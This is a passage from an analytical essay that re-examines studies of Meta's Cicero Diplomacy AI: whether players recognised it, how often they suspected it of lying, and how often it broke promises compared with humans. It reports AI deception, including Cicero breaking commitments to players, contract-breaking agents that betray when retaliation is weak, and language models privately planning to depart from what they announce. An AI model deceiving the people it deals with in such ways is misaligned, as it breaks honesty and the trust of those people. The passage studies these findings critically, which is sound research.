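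The score is less impressive than it looks, because the model that never saw the plan still matched it 83.3% of the time. Many Diplomacy messages name no move and so can't contradict one, and in many positions the sensible move is easy to guess. It is fairer to compare the mismatches, which fell from 21 messages without the plan to nine with it, a drop of a little over half. That is a real improvement, although the small sample leaves an uncertainty of about five percentage points either way on the final figure.

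Both experts were co-authors of the paper. They knew that a model had written every message but not which of the three, so the comparison between the versions is reasonably fair. The absolute percentages are less reliable, since an outside judge might have been stricter. The two experts also picked the situations from human games for their "interestingness". People had written the earlier messages in those situations, whereas in the league Cicero had to continue from its own. The developers had found that one short or incoherent message made further ones more likely.

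The choice of situations may also have made Cicero look worse. Only 2% of the messages used to calibrate the correspondence filter contradicted the plan, compared with 7% here. The most likely explanation is that experts looking for interesting situations avoided dull ones, where a player writes "ok" or "good luck" and commits to nothing.

The lower figure is probably the better guide for an ordinary opponent. It implies about one contradictory message per game after filtering, so a given player would have received one in roughly every six games. That player could not have distinguished it from a promise that Cicero dropped a minute later. If league players caught Cicero breaking its word more often than that, the usual reason was probably that Cicero had changed its plan after sending the message.

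## Could players recognise Cicero once they knew an AI was playing?

Unlike Meta, Wongkamjan and colleagues told players beforehand that a computer was taking part and asked them to guess which opponents were human. They conclude that people can identify Cicero reliably, though not perfectly. The score behind that conclusion is much weaker evidence than it looks, because a player who couldn't tell Cicero from the humans could have matched it.

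### The 24 games

Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero took the remaining seats. Over the 24 games, people filled 69 seats and Cicero 99, an average of about three people and four Ciceros per game. In the earlier league, each game had one Cicero and six people.

The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums, including Reddit and a Diplomacy server on Discord. They paid at least $70 for a game of about three hours and collected no demographic information. Some people played more than one game, so fewer than 69 people filled the 69 seats.

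Each turn, human players entered their planned moves before negotiating. The researchers logged the planned moves that Cicero used to write its messages. Everyone then negotiated for ten minutes, twice as long as in the league. Human players labelled each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false. They also guessed whether each opposing power was a human or an AI before everyone submitted final orders. Games typically lasted 14 turns.

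The 24 games produced 27,665 messages and 3,960 records of planned moves. Cicero wrote 20,270 of the messages. People played France 14 times but England only five. This makes some comparisons between humans and Cicero uneven, but it should matter less for whether players could recognise Cicero.

The set-up probably made Cicero easier to spot than in an ordinary game, because someone who has to judge the truth of every message reads more carefully than someone skimming six conversations at once. But Wongkamjan and colleagues suspect that the number of messages in the early turns overwhelmed inexperienced players, and they suggest 15-minute turns for future games. Their paper doesn't specify whether players knew how many of their opponents were Ciceros.

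### The recognition scores

After the first turn of movement, players' guesses had an average F-score of 0.58. The score rose throughout the game, reaching 0.81 at the end. People playing against Cicero for the first time finished at 0.77.

Returning players did better, but the paper shows their scores only as a smoothed curve. To produce the overall average, their final score would need to be about 0.85 if they filled half the seats, or about 0.89 if they filled a third.

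Wongkamjan and colleagues take these results to mean that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know that such programs exist. Scores rose, and experienced players did better than beginners, as one would expect if players were learning to recognise Cicero. But an F-score is hard to interpret without knowing what players would score by guessing, and in these games they could score well that way.

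### What a score of 0.81 is worth

In a game with three people and four Ciceros, each person has six opponents, four of them Ciceros. A player who ignored the messages and called all six an AI would be right about four of them, for a precision of 0.67, and would find every Cicero, for a recall of 1.

F = (2 × 0.67 × 1) / (0.67 + 1) = 0.80

That is almost the same as the average score at the end of the study, and higher than the first-time players' 0.77.

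A player who accuses every opponent of being Cicero scores 0.91 in a game with two people, where each faces five Ciceros, and 0.67 in a game with four people. Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report how many games there were of each size, but with 69 human seats in 24 games, between 63% and 68% of all the opponents that people faced must have been Ciceros. Accusing everyone in every game would therefore have scored between 0.78 and 0.81 overall.

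Guessing can also produce the rise in scores during the game. If a player decides by coin toss whether to call each opponent an AI, about two thirds of their AI calls will be right and they will find half the Ciceros, which gives an F-score of about 0.57. The players' average after the first turn was 0.58. If they then became more willing to call opponents AIs, their score would climb towards 0.80 even if they never got better at telling Cicero from a person. Returning players might have an advantage for the same reason, since they would know from their last game that most of their opponents were likely to be AIs.

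None of this proves that the players were guessing. In the same game of three people and four Ciceros, a player who accuses three Ciceros and neither human scores 0.86. A player who accuses three Ciceros and one human scores 0.75, which is lower than the score of a player who accuses all six opponents, even though each of these two players judges four of the six correctly. Players with real but imperfect judgement could easily average 0.81.

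All of this assumes that the score measures how well players identified the Ciceros. The June 2024 preprint never defines the score. The closest it comes is a figure caption about players "correctly identifying other players as Cicero", which suggests that Cicero is the class being scored. The ACL Anthology page for the published paper by Wongkamjan and colleagues links to a PDF and a video, but not to data or code for recalculating the result.

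The result would be much more impressive under each of the three other plausible definitions. The table assumes that a player's six opponents are four Ciceros and two humans.

| What the score measures | Best expected score without recognising anyone | What 0.81 would then mean |
|---|---|---|
| F-score for finding Ciceros | 0.80, by calling everyone an AI | No evidence of recognition |
| F-score for finding humans | 0.50, by calling everyone human | Clear recognition |
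| Average of those two F-scores | 0.50, by calling four opponents an AI at random | Clear recognition |
| Share of all guesses that are correct | 0.67, by calling everyone an AI | Moderate recognition |

The last definition makes some sense, because one common way of averaging F-scores over two classes gives exactly the share of correct guesses. Under any of the last three definitions, a player who identified both humans but mistook one Cicero for a human would score about 0.81.

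The first definition is still the most natural reading of the caption. If it is correct, the published scores don't support the claim that people could reliably identify Cicero.

Late in the game, some powers have lost all their units, and the paper doesn't make clear whether players still had to guess about them. The human players generally ended with fewer supply centres than Cicero, so they were probably eliminated more often. If one of the two humans in the example is eliminated and only survivors count, four of the remaining five opponents are Ciceros. Accusing everyone would then score 0.89, which is better than the players' 0.81.

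We could mostly settle whether players recognised Cicero if we knew how many Ciceros and how many human players they labelled as AI, and how many of each they labelled as human. Wongkamjan and colleagues publish counts of this kind for lie detection, but not for recognition.

### Did players treat Cicero differently?

The players' own lies are better evidence that they could tell Cicero from people. They marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as lies, but only about 2% of their messages to other people. They were also about twice as likely to suspect that a message was a lie if it came from Cicero. Players who could not tell which opponent was Cicero would have had no obvious reason to treat it so differently.

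The fact that people lied more to Cicero isn't conclusive evidence that they recognised it. Cicero was usually the stronger opponent, and players may lie more to whoever threatens them. USC Viterbi reported that humans lied more to Cicero "once they recognized it as an AI", but the paper sorts the lies by the recipient's actual identity, not by who the sender thought it was. Comparing each lie with the sender's guess at the time would test the claim, and the researchers collected both.

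The players were not very confident that they could identify the AIs. Of the 42 who responded to the statement "I am able to identify all AIs" in the study's survey, 12 agreed, 14 disagreed and 16 chose the middle option. Because the statement was about all AIs, a player who usually got five out of six right could reasonably have disagreed.

### What could have given Cicero away

Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report what players looked for when guessing. Cicero differed from the human players in several documented ways, any of which might have been a clue.

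The easiest difference to measure is the number of messages. Cicero sent about 205 per seat and the humans about 107. Human players could not have seen most of that gap, since nearly two thirds of Cicero's messages went to other copies of Cicero. Over a whole game, each Cicero sent each human opponent 25 to 27 messages, while each person sent each other person 15 to 17. The ranges again reflect the unknown mix of game sizes. Per turn, a Cicero sent each human opponent nearly two messages, and a person sent slightly more than one. A player comparing six conversations over three hours could have noticed the difference, although a chatty human would look much the same.

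*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on Cicero's phrasing. The study turned Cicero into an adviser called Pholus, which suggested moves and messages that players could accept or ignore. In 12 games with 41 players, beginners accepted about a third of the suggested moves but only 6.3% of the messages. Experienced players accepted 3.4% of the messages. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the advice could be too general or not match what the player wanted.

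Players who rejected a suggested message often sent something very similar, so the rejections may not mean that Cicero's messages are recognisably bland. In one case, Pholus suggested "bounce in Galicia again?" and the player wrote "Do you want to bounce in Galicia again?" (A bounce is when two units try to enter the same region and both fail.) Gu and colleagues found many such pairs. Cicero seems to have written much as people do, at least when discussing specific moves.

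Pholus's judgement about what to discuss was sometimes stranger. After a player running Italy captured Warsaw from Russia, Russia asked about the attack. Pholus suggested replying "I thought you were lying" and complaining that only Turkey had listened to Italy's concerns. The player instead ignored Russia, asked Turkey to support the army in Warsaw, and kept the city. Russia might have found the suggested reply evasive or confusing, but people under pressure also write messages like that.

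Another possible clue is inconsistency between a player's words and moves. Pholus sometimes recommended hostile moves against a power with which the player had said they wanted an alliance. When Cicero was playing for itself, the equivalent would be to chat warmly about cooperation and then attack. This is ordinary in Diplomacy when one opponent does it, but more suspicious when several do it in the same way, and these games had up to five Ciceros each.

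Jonathan May, one of the study's co-authors, told USC Viterbi that Cicero doesn't react much to what other players say. This may be the most useful clue, since a person can test for it by making a proposal and seeing whether the other player's moves change. The study also found that people had less success changing Cicero's plans than changing each other's. But the test is slow, because a player sees the results only once per turn, and a stubborn human would fail it too.

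Finally, Cicero played well, so by the later turns a player who assumed that the largest powers were AIs would often have been right without reading any messages. A correct guess made this way wouldn't show that Cicero's conversation had given it away.

### Why the league looked so different

Only one league player is known to have suspected a bot, and that was in a chat after the game. The league players and the 2024 players had different tasks, so comparing this with the 0.81 doesn't show that a warning was all people needed. The 2024 players had to guess whether each opponent was a computer and could revise their guesses as the game went on. According to Wongkamjan and colleagues, Meta's team asked only after the games whether any opponent had been a computer.

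The warning also came with other changes. Players had ten minutes per turn instead of five, and several Ciceros to compare with one another. People in the league wrote more to Cicero than it wrote to them, while people in the 2024 games wrote less than Cicero did, about 18 to 20 messages per game to each one. Cicero might therefore have stood out in 2024 as unusually talkative, which it was not in the league.

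The league's format would have suited a recognition test much better. With one Cicero among six opponents, a player who accused everyone would have had a precision of 0.17 and an F-score of 0.29, so an F-score of 0.81 could not have come from accusing everyone.

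## Did players think Cicero was lying, and were they right?

Players in the 2024 games believed most of what Cicero wrote, but they suspected it of lying about twice as often as they suspected each other. Human players labeled their own messages as honest or deceptive, so the researchers could check suspicions about those messages, and the suspicions were nearly always wrong. Suspicions of Cicero are harder to check because it did not label its messages.

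### How often players suspected a lie

Wongkamjan and colleagues report that players marked as lies 1,005 of the 6,960 messages they received from Cicero (14.4%) and 162 of the 2,276 they received from other people (7.1%).

The gap would have felt wider during a game, because each Cicero also wrote more than each human. Over a game, the average player marked nearly four messages from each Cicero as lies, but only a little more than one from each human opponent.

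These marks are a crude measure of what players thought. Players had no neutral option for incoming messages, so they had to mark even vague or nonsensical ones as truth or lie. They may also have marked many messages as true just because nothing in them seemed worrying.

### What players said in the survey

The study's survey asked players to rate their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The table below converts the published percentages into counts out of 42 responses per statement, grouping the two lowest ratings together and the two highest together.

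| Statement | Disagreed | Middle option | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human players communicated transparently | 9 | 14 | 19 |
| AI players communicated transparently | 16 | 19 | 7 |
| I was able to make plans with other players | 13 | 15 | 14 |
| I was able to make plans with the AIs | 22 | 8 | 12 |
| I enjoy talking with the AIs | 22 | 14 | 6 |
| I am able to identify all AIs | 14 | 16 | 12 |

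The answers on transparency fit the lie marks. Players described humans as transparent in nearly half the responses, but described the AIs that way in only one in six. Transparency differs slightly from honesty, however, since a player can withhold a plan without saying anything false.

Players were more divided about making plans. Almost as many said they could make plans with the AIs as with other players, but many more said they could not. The phrase "other players" could include the AIs, although Wongkamjan and colleagues take it to mean humans.

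Players said they enjoyed talking with the AIs in only six responses. This is hard to reconcile with Meta AI's claim that people often favoured working with Cicero, although Meta's players thought they were talking to a person, while these players knew about the AI.

The survey's 42 responses probably include several from people who played more than once, since a question about the player's own skill at Diplomacy drew only 25. The paper doesn't specify whether players had learned which opponents were AIs before they answered. If they hadn't, they were rating the opponents they believed to be AIs, and they may have believed it partly because those opponents were evasive. The survey also had free-text questions, but the paper quotes none of the answers, which might have shown what players considered a lie.

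### How often the suspicions were right

The messages between people give the cleanest test because both the sender and the receiver labelled them. Senders marked 45 of these messages as lies and receivers marked 162, but they agreed on only five.

The researchers also asked experts to check 1,868 messages that human players had received in four of the games. The experts labelled 12 of them as lies, while the players had marked 289. Again, the two groups had five messages in common, so seven of the experts' lies had gone unnoticed. For this sample, the calculation is:

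Precision = 5 / 289 = 0.017

Recall = 5 / (5 + 7) = 0.42

F = (2 × 0.017 × 0.42) / (0.017 + 0.42) = 0.03

| | Messages between people, checked against senders' labels | Messages in four games, checked against expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 2,276 | 1,868 |
| Marked as lies by receivers | 162 | 289 |
| Lies according to the check | 45 | 12 |
| Correct suspicions | 5 | 5 |
| Precision | 0.03 | 0.02 |
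| Recall | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| F-score | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Correct suspicions expected from marking at random | 3.2 | 1.9 |

The last row shows how many lies players would have caught if they had marked the same number of messages at random. In messages between people, they caught five lies, compared with about three expected by chance. Random marking would do that well roughly one time in five, so this is no real evidence that players could tell when another person was lying.

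Players look slightly better in the expert-checked sample. They caught five of the 12 lies, while random marking would catch about two and would do as well less than 3% of the time. That is a recall of 0.42, but with so few lies the true figure could plausibly be anything from a fifth to two thirds. By the experts' labels, players judged 84% of the messages correctly, but they would have been right more than 99% of the time if they had marked every message as honest.

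But players who mark too many messages as lies aren't necessarily playing badly. If England thinks there is a one in ten chance that Germany is lying about Sweden, it could sensibly leave a unit guarding Norway, because losing a supply centre is worse than wasting a move. If players marked every message they meant to guard against, most of their marks would be wrong even if their judgement was good.

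The experts probably also missed some of the lies in the received messages, since they recognised so few of the lies that senders had admitted to. A few of the 284 suspicions they rejected may therefore have been correct. But this doesn't fully explain the players' low precision, because it was nearly as low when measured against the senders' own labels.

Labelling messages one at a time also makes some deceptions hard to find. In an example from Wongkamjan and colleagues, France and Germany exchange about a dozen friendly messages, discuss joint action against England and agree to keep units away from their shared border, but Germany intends to move into the Ruhr, on that border, the same turn. Either player could read most of these messages as true. A reader who marked only the border message as deceptive would miss how the other messages had made it believable.

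### Why suspicions of Cicero are harder to check

Cicero's software has no step that judges whether a message is false, so the researchers could not collect the sender's own label of which messages were lies. Asking the language model afterwards whether it had lied would not have helped much, because it would have generated a plausible answer instead of reporting a belief it had held.

That leaves expert judgement and the comparison with moves, which misses false claims about friendship or about what a third player said.

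The expert-checked sample doesn't settle how often players were right when they suspected Cicero, because the published counts combine messages from Cicero and from people. Across all 24 games, Cicero wrote about three quarters of the messages that people received. If the sample has a similar mix, most of the 289 suspicions were about Cicero, and the experts agreed with at most five of those. Players in these four games were also slightly more suspicious, marking 15.5% of incoming messages as lies compared with 12.6% in the whole study.

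### How often people lied to Cicero

Human players marked 318 of their own messages as lies. They had sent 273 of these to Cicero and 45 to other people.

Wongkamjan and colleagues divide the number of lies to Cicero and the number of lies to people by 7,395, the total number of messages humans sent. This gives 3.7% and 0.6%, which makes it look as if people lied to Cicero six times as often. But people sent many more messages to Cicero than to each other, because most of their opponents were Ciceros. Even if they had lied to everyone at the same rate, the percentage for Cicero would have been more than twice as high.

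It is better to divide each number by the messages sent to that kind of opponent:

| Recipient | Lies | Messages sent | Share of all 7,395 messages | Share of messages to that recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 273 | 5,151 | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Other people | 45 | 2,276 | 0.6% | 2.0% |

People still lied to Cicero more often than to other people, but about 2.7 times as often instead of six. (The two message counts add up to 7,427, which is 32 more than the published total, but the difference is too small to affect the result.) Wongkamjan and colleagues did use separate totals for Cicero and for people when they analyzed suspicion, so the paper calculated its two comparisons differently.

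The average player told about one lie per game to each Cicero, and lied to about one in three of their human opponents.

Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied more to Cicero because they believed it did not hold grudges. This is a guess, since none of the published survey statements mentions grudges. The belief would have been partly justified, because the model that estimates Cicero's prospects ignores the dialogue. Cicero's playing strength may have been another reason.

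### How this compares with games between people

The 2020 study by Peskov, Cheng and colleagues provides a comparison because no AI played in its 12 games. They collected labels from receivers as well as senders to determine which lies succeeded, according to the dataset's page, *Diplomacy*.

By Wongkamjan and colleagues' 2025 count, senders marked 4.9% of those messages as lies. In the 2024 games, the rate was 5.3% for messages to Cicero and 2.0% for messages between people. On this comparison, people lied to Cicero about as often as Diplomacy players normally lie, and were unusually honest with each other.

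One possible explanation is that the humans tended to side with each other once they knew that machines were playing. However, the studies labeled messages differently. Senders in 2024 could mark a message as neutral, which would tend to reduce the number of lies, but the definition of a lie was also broader, which would tend to increase it. These differences affected messages to Cicero and to people alike, so they can't explain the gap between 5.3% and 2.0%. They do make the match with 4.9% less meaningful, as do the differences in players and conditions.

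The dataset page includes a conversation in which one human player deceives another. Russia greets Turkey as a neighbour and proposes an alliance. Turkey likes the idea and suggests that both stay out of the Black Sea, and Russia agrees. Russia labelled both its proposal and its agreement as lies, while Turkey labelled both as true.

The following year Turkey asks Russia to withdraw its fleet from the Black Sea. Russia apologises for missing the message and promises to leave, this time labelling its reply as true. Turkey believes this too. In the last message, from 1905, Russia apologises for stabbing Turkey earlier. Turkey did not label this message, but had marked every previous one from Russia as true, even after finding a Russian fleet where Russia had promised not to put one.

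A single conversation can't show how often players miss lies, but this one fits the 2024 result for messages between people, in which players did not suspect 40 of 45 lies. Both studies involved Diplomacy players who expect lies, so inexperience with lying in the game is not a good explanation for the failures.

### Why players suspected Cicero more

Players marked 1,005 of Cicero's messages as lies. If they had suspected Cicero at the same rate as they suspected each other, they would have marked about 495. The difference of about 510 amounts to about two extra suspicions per game for each Cicero that a player faced.

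Cicero did deceive some people. Park and colleagues document cases in which it broke commitments to human players. But deception probably explains only a small part of the difference. The researchers' program found 53 messages in which Cicero broke its word to a human, so even if players had suspected every one of them, more than 450 extra suspicions would remain unexplained. The program misses lies that don't concern moves, but there would have to be very many of them to explain the rest.

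One broken promise could also make a player suspect many later messages. A player who has lost Norway to Germany, for example, will doubt Germany's next ten messages. But broken promises should have increased suspicion of humans at least as much, because by the same program's count people broke promises to each other more often than Cicero broke promises to them.

Cicero's filters could leave it giving vague replies about a planned attack, so some players may have noticed that it was withholding something. A player who marked such a reply as a lie would be wrong about the message but right to suspect danger. The mark would not count as a success under either the experts' labels or the comparison with moves.

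Confused messages are a more promising explanation. USC Viterbi reported that Cicero's messages often lacked coherence, and players had no button for marking messages that made no sense. In the exchange about Venice, a stranger playing Italy might easily have concluded that Austria was lying, because a person who proposes a move and then objects to it has usually changed sides.

Nonsensical messages were probably too rare to explain all 510 extra suspicions. HalaNisu informally counted less than one such message per copy of Cicero, while there were about two extra suspicions per copy. Milder problems, such as a friendly message followed by an unfriendly move, could explain the rest.

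**Knowing that an AI was playing** could have made players more suspicious of everyone, including the humans. It explains the difference only if players had some idea of which opponents were Ciceros, and the recognition scores don't prove that they did. But even if players often guessed wrong, their distrust of supposed machines could still have fallen mostly on the real ones, because about two thirds of their opponents were Ciceros and an odd message could make a Cicero seem more like a machine.

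Wongkamjan and colleagues have the data to test this, because players guessed on every turn whether each opponent was human or AI, but the paper does not report suspicion separately by guess. If knowledge of the AI was responsible, players should have suspected a Cicero they took for a human about as rarely as they suspected actual humans, and they should have been more suspicious of humans they mistook for Cicero. If the messages themselves were responsible, Cicero should have drawn extra suspicion whatever players thought it was.

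Without that test, the most plausible explanation is that confusing messages and a warning about AI together made players suspicious. A player who receives an odd message from Germany has a reason to think that Germany is a machine, and then reads Germany's next message less charitably. This would lead players to suspect many truthful messages, as they did in the expert-checked sample.

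## Did Cicero break its word less often than the humans?

By the best available count, from Wongkamjan and colleagues, Cicero broke promises to people about half as often per message as people broke promises to each other, even though players suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. But the count relied on a program that extracted promises from English messages, and experts who checked a sample of the breaches it flagged rejected about half. The gap is also much smaller if we count breaches per opponent instead of per message.

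### How the program finds a broken promise

The idea of a broken commitment came from Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), they built artificial Diplomacy players that negotiate by exchanging formal contracts. A contract lists the actions that each side may take next turn, and any other action violates it. These agents don't use English, so checking for a violation is simple. Wongkamjan and colleagues wanted to check for broken commitments in ordinary conversation, where someone first has to work out what a player promised.

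Their program first turns each message into an Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a graph of who does what. *Abstract Meaning Representation for Sembanking* (Banarescu, Bonial and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the format with "The boy wants to go". The graph has nodes for the boy, wanting and going, and it links the boy to the other two because he does both. Sentences with the same meaning should get the same graph, so the program should treat "my fleet goes to Sweden" and "I'm moving the fleet to Sweden" alike.

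Next, the program extracts the promised move from the graph. If Germany writes that its fleet will go to Sweden, the program extracts an order for the fleet in the Skagerrak to enter Sweden. If Germany only answers "agreed", the program takes the move from England's previous message, because Wongkamjan and colleagues treat accepting a proposal as promising to carry it out.

Finally, the program compares the move with the orders that Germany submitted:

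BC(a, A) = 1 if a ∉ A, and 0 otherwise

A message counts as a broken commitment if the move it promises is not among the sender's final orders. For example, if Germany promises to move a fleet to Sweden but orders it to attack Norway, that message counts as one broken commitment. The broken-commitment rate is the number of these messages divided by the number of all messages sent.

The formula doesn't account for warnings. If Germany promises Sweden to England in minute two, then warns England in minute six that it has to defend Denmark instead, the first message still counts as a broken commitment.

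### How well the program reads Diplomacy messages

Annotators wrote graphs by hand for 8,878 utterances from Peskov's games between people. The researchers used 5,054 sentences from this collection to train the parser, the part that produces the graphs, and kept others to test it. The annotators could see who was writing to whom, the season and the map. They gave 4,412 of the utterances an empty graph because they contained no intended move, as in "Lemme think about your idea". Only 598 contained complete information. The other 3,868 left something out, such as the location of a unit or the plan the sender was agreeing to. Players can write this way because both sides can see the board.

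Wongkamjan and colleagues measured accuracy with SMATCH, which *Smatch* (Cai and Knight, 2013) defines as an F-score over the individual facts in two graphs. "The boy wants to go" contains six such facts and "the boy wants the football" contains five. They share four, which gives a precision of 4/5, a recall of 4/6 and a score of 0.73. The researchers multiply the score by 100, so a perfect parser would get 100.

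A parser trained on general English scored 22.8 on Diplomacy messages. Training it on the annotated Diplomacy messages raised this to 61.9, and adding the sender and recipient to its input raised it to 65.4. Replacing pronouns with country names, and some abbreviations with full province names, raised the score to 66.6. The starting score was probably low partly because the Diplomacy annotators left out anything irrelevant to the game, while a general parser is meant to represent everything.

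A score of 66.6 is decent for game chat. Most of the specialised parsers tested in *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) scored between about 81 and 84.5 on a standard test set, but Banarescu and colleagues found that newly trained human annotators scored 71 against each other on web text.

The score doesn't measure how often the program gets the promise right, though. Suppose a simplified graph of "my fleet moves to Sweden" contains five facts, and the parser gets four right but puts Norway in place of Sweden. Its SMATCH score is 0.80, but the program will look for the wrong move in the final orders.

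AMR also omits tense and does not distinguish real events from hypothetical or future ones, so "My fleet went to Sweden" and "My fleet will go to Sweden" get the same graph, although only the second is a promise. Wongkamjan and colleagues also report that the parser sometimes dropped a condition attached to a promise or added a move to a message that said only "Sure".

### The rates, and how many breaches were real

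The researchers asked experts to check the program on 4,792 messages. It flagged 39, and the experts considered 20 of those to be lies. It missed eight others that they considered lies.

Precision = 20 / (20 + 19) = 0.51

Recall = 20 / (20 + 8) = 0.71

If these figures hold for all 24 games, we can estimate how many of the flagged messages were real breaches, and then the total number of breaches, including those the program missed.

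| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged | Published rate | Flags likely to be real | Estimated total with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 27 | 38 |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% | 39 | 55 |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 32 | 45 |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 18 | 25 |

About 27 of the 53 breaches that the program attributed to Cicero were probably real, as were about 18 of the 35 between people. These estimates are rough because the program's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, was estimated from only 39 flags. The true precision could plausibly be from 0.36 to 0.66, which would mean 19 to 35 real breaches by Cicero and 13 to 23 between people.

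Together, the Ciceros broke their word to human players an estimated 38 times, or between one and two times per game. Park and colleagues describe a "clear pattern" of broken commitments in Cicero's earlier games, and that could be true even if people broke their word more often than Cicero did.

The experts were looking for lies, while the formula flags any promise the sender didn't keep. Some of the 19 false alarms may therefore be broken promises that the experts attributed to an honest change of plan. This matters especially for Cicero, because its software often revises a plan without telling the player affected. The program's precision at detecting broken promises may therefore be higher than 0.51. Even the experts may have overcounted Cicero's lies, since they could not see its plans.

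### Could the program's errors reverse the ranking?

Correcting every row of the table by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged. It could reverse only if the program made different mistakes with Cicero's messages than with people's.

Cicero may well have broken its word less often than the humans. The parser used to extract promises was trained on messages written by people, so it may interpret Cicero's less accurately. But Cicero writes its messages from a list of planned moves, which could make its promises more explicit and easier to extract. People who often answer "sure" would also be wrongly flagged for broken promises more often than a player who writes in full sentences.

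Cicero's flagged rate towards humans is about half the rate between humans, so the true rates would be equal only if the program was right about twice as often when it flagged Cicero. If 70% of the flags on Cicero and 34% of those on humans were correct, for example, both would have a corrected rate of about 0.5%. Wongkamjan and colleagues pool all senders in their accuracy check, so it doesn't rule this out.

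Their other results do make it unlikely. A separate table covers 1,611 messages that people sent in four games, 16 of which the experts labelled as lies. The 4,792 messages in the accuracy check are about as many as four games would produce. If they came from the same four games, which the paper doesn't state outright, Cicero sent the remaining 3,181 messages and the experts found 12 lies in them. That is a rate of 0.4% for Cicero and 1.0% for people, calculated without the parser.

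This also limits how far the program's precision could differ between Cicero and people. At most 12 of the 20 lies it correctly flagged could have been Cicero's. If the flags in the sample followed the overall rates, about 19 were on Cicero's messages and 20 on people's, so the precision would have been at most 0.63 for Cicero and at least 0.40 for people. That gap is too small to reverse the ranking.

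The experts missed nearly all the lies that people admitted to, and they may have missed just as many of Cicero's. But the experts' labels and an automatic method, though both imperfect, each put Cicero's rate per message at half the human rate or less.

### What the program cannot see

The program detects only promises about specific moves, so it misses false offers of friendship. Wongkamjan and colleagues acknowledge that people often lie about relationships.

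The players' own labels suggest that the program misses many lies. People marked 318 of their messages as lies, while the program flagged only 98 of their messages as broken promises, including many false alarms. By their own labels, people lied to Cicero 2.7 times as often as to each other. According to the program, they broke promises to Cicero slightly less often than to each other (1.2% versus 1.5%), though the difference is small enough to be chance. Much of the extra lying to Cicero must have been about something other than the next set of orders, or in a form that the parser couldn't read.

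The count also misses Cicero's false alliance talk. When Cicero proposes a long-term friendship, it has no long-term plan that the proposal could match or contradict. The count favors whichever side more often offers lasting alliances it won't keep. That is quite possibly the humans, since feigned friendship is a basic skill in Diplomacy.

The program also looks back only one message, so it can't connect a final "ok, let's do that" to a plan proposed five messages earlier. Players often agree on a plan over many messages, and Wongkamjan and colleagues say that they therefore miss deception in the longer conversations that people have.

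### Per message, per opponent or per promise

Measuring broken promises per message favours players who send more messages, and Cicero wrote to each human opponent far more often than people wrote to each other. If two players each break one promise, the one who sent more messages has the lower rate.

If we count per opponent instead, most of the gap disappears. The program flagged about one breach for every five pairings of a Cicero writing to a person, and about one for every four pairings of a person writing to another person. The exact figures depend on how many games had two, three or four people. Cicero and the people it faced are better matched, because the comparison covers exactly the same pairs of players. There the program flagged 53 breaches by Cicero and 63 by the people, a difference that could easily be chance.

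Cicero broke its word less often per message than the humans did, and a player deciding whether to believe the next message should care about that rate. But Cicero and the humans look about equally likely to break a promise at some point in the game, which matters to a player judging how far to trust a neighbour over the whole game.

Neither rate measures the share of its promises that Cicero kept, because Wongkamjan and colleagues don't publish a count of promises. Suppose 20% of people's messages to each other contained a promise but only 8% of Cicero's messages to people did. Then people would have broken about 7.7% of their promises and Cicero about 9.5%, reversing the ranking. The true shares of messages containing a promise are probably closer than that. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that Cicero and people tried to persuade others at about the same rate, in around 8% of messages,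 so both probably discussed specific moves about equally often, though suggesting a move is not the same as promising one.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) does count this way for other, later language models, reporting the share of its promises that each model broke over eight games as France. The models most often broke promises to give support or to attack. They also differed in what they promised, and nearly half of one model's promises were to attack. A player who mostly promises to stay neutral may therefore look more reliable than one who promises help, so a fair comparison between Cicero and people would also have to consider the kinds of promises they made.

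### Less deception or less skilful deception?

Wongkamjan and colleagues describe humans as "more deceptive" than Cicero in summarising their results, but their abstract attributes the limits of communication between AI and people to AI's "difficulty with deception and persuasion". Deceiving less is different from being bad at deceiving. USC Viterbi also makes both claims without distinguishing them, reporting that Cicero is less deceptive and then quoting May's remark that it "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

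The broken-commitment rates are evidence only of how often Cicero deceived people. A player who seldom makes false promises will tend to have a low rate, whether they are bad at lying or don't want to lie. Cicero's developers built it to write messages that match its plans, so a low rate could mean that the design worked.

Proving that Cicero deceived less would require a record of what each player planned when they made a promise. *When Agents Lie*, a study of language models in repeated games, gets such a record by having each model state its intention privately before it makes a public announcement and then acts. In the games with the most deception, the models had already privately planned over 90% of their departures from what they announced. In Diplomacy, this method would show which promises were false from the start and which ones a player later dropped.

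To prove that Cicero deceived less *skilfully*, researchers would need to measure how often the other player believed its false promise, changed their orders because of it, and lost something as a result. Wongkamjan and colleagues collected some of this data, since players labelled each of Cicero's messages as true or false. If players marked most of the 53 flagged messages as true, Cicero's broken promises were generally believable. The paper doesn't report how many they marked that way.

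Skilful deception can also be rare. Kramár and colleagues found that agents that broke contracts whenever it seemed profitable won two or three times as often as agents that always kept them. This advantage fell sharply when the other agents retaliated by trying to lower the offender's chances. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, describe a retaliating agent as "an opponent with a grudge".

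The researchers then tuned an agent to choose when to break contracts with these opponents. It did so only when the immediate gain was large and the others were too weak to retaliate much, which usually happened late in the game. It kept at least 99.7% of its contracts, so it would have looked almost perfectly honest if judged only by how often it broke its word. It still won slightly more often than the agents that punished betrayal, by 1.0% or 1.7% depending on how the agents negotiated.

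This is the closest any of these studies comes to using game results to measure the value of deception. But it measures the value of a general policy of breaking contracts between artificial agents, and Cicero wasn't one of them. Wongkamjan and colleagues' 2024 study records how many supply centres each player finished with, but doesn't connect those totals to individual lies.

Their later study, on detecting lies, does estimate the value of a single lie. Wongkamjan and colleagues use the part of Cicero's software that predicts future scores to calculate what they call the "edge":

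Edge = (deceiver's expected score if the victim follows the proposal) − (deceiver's expected score if the victim keeps to their own plan)

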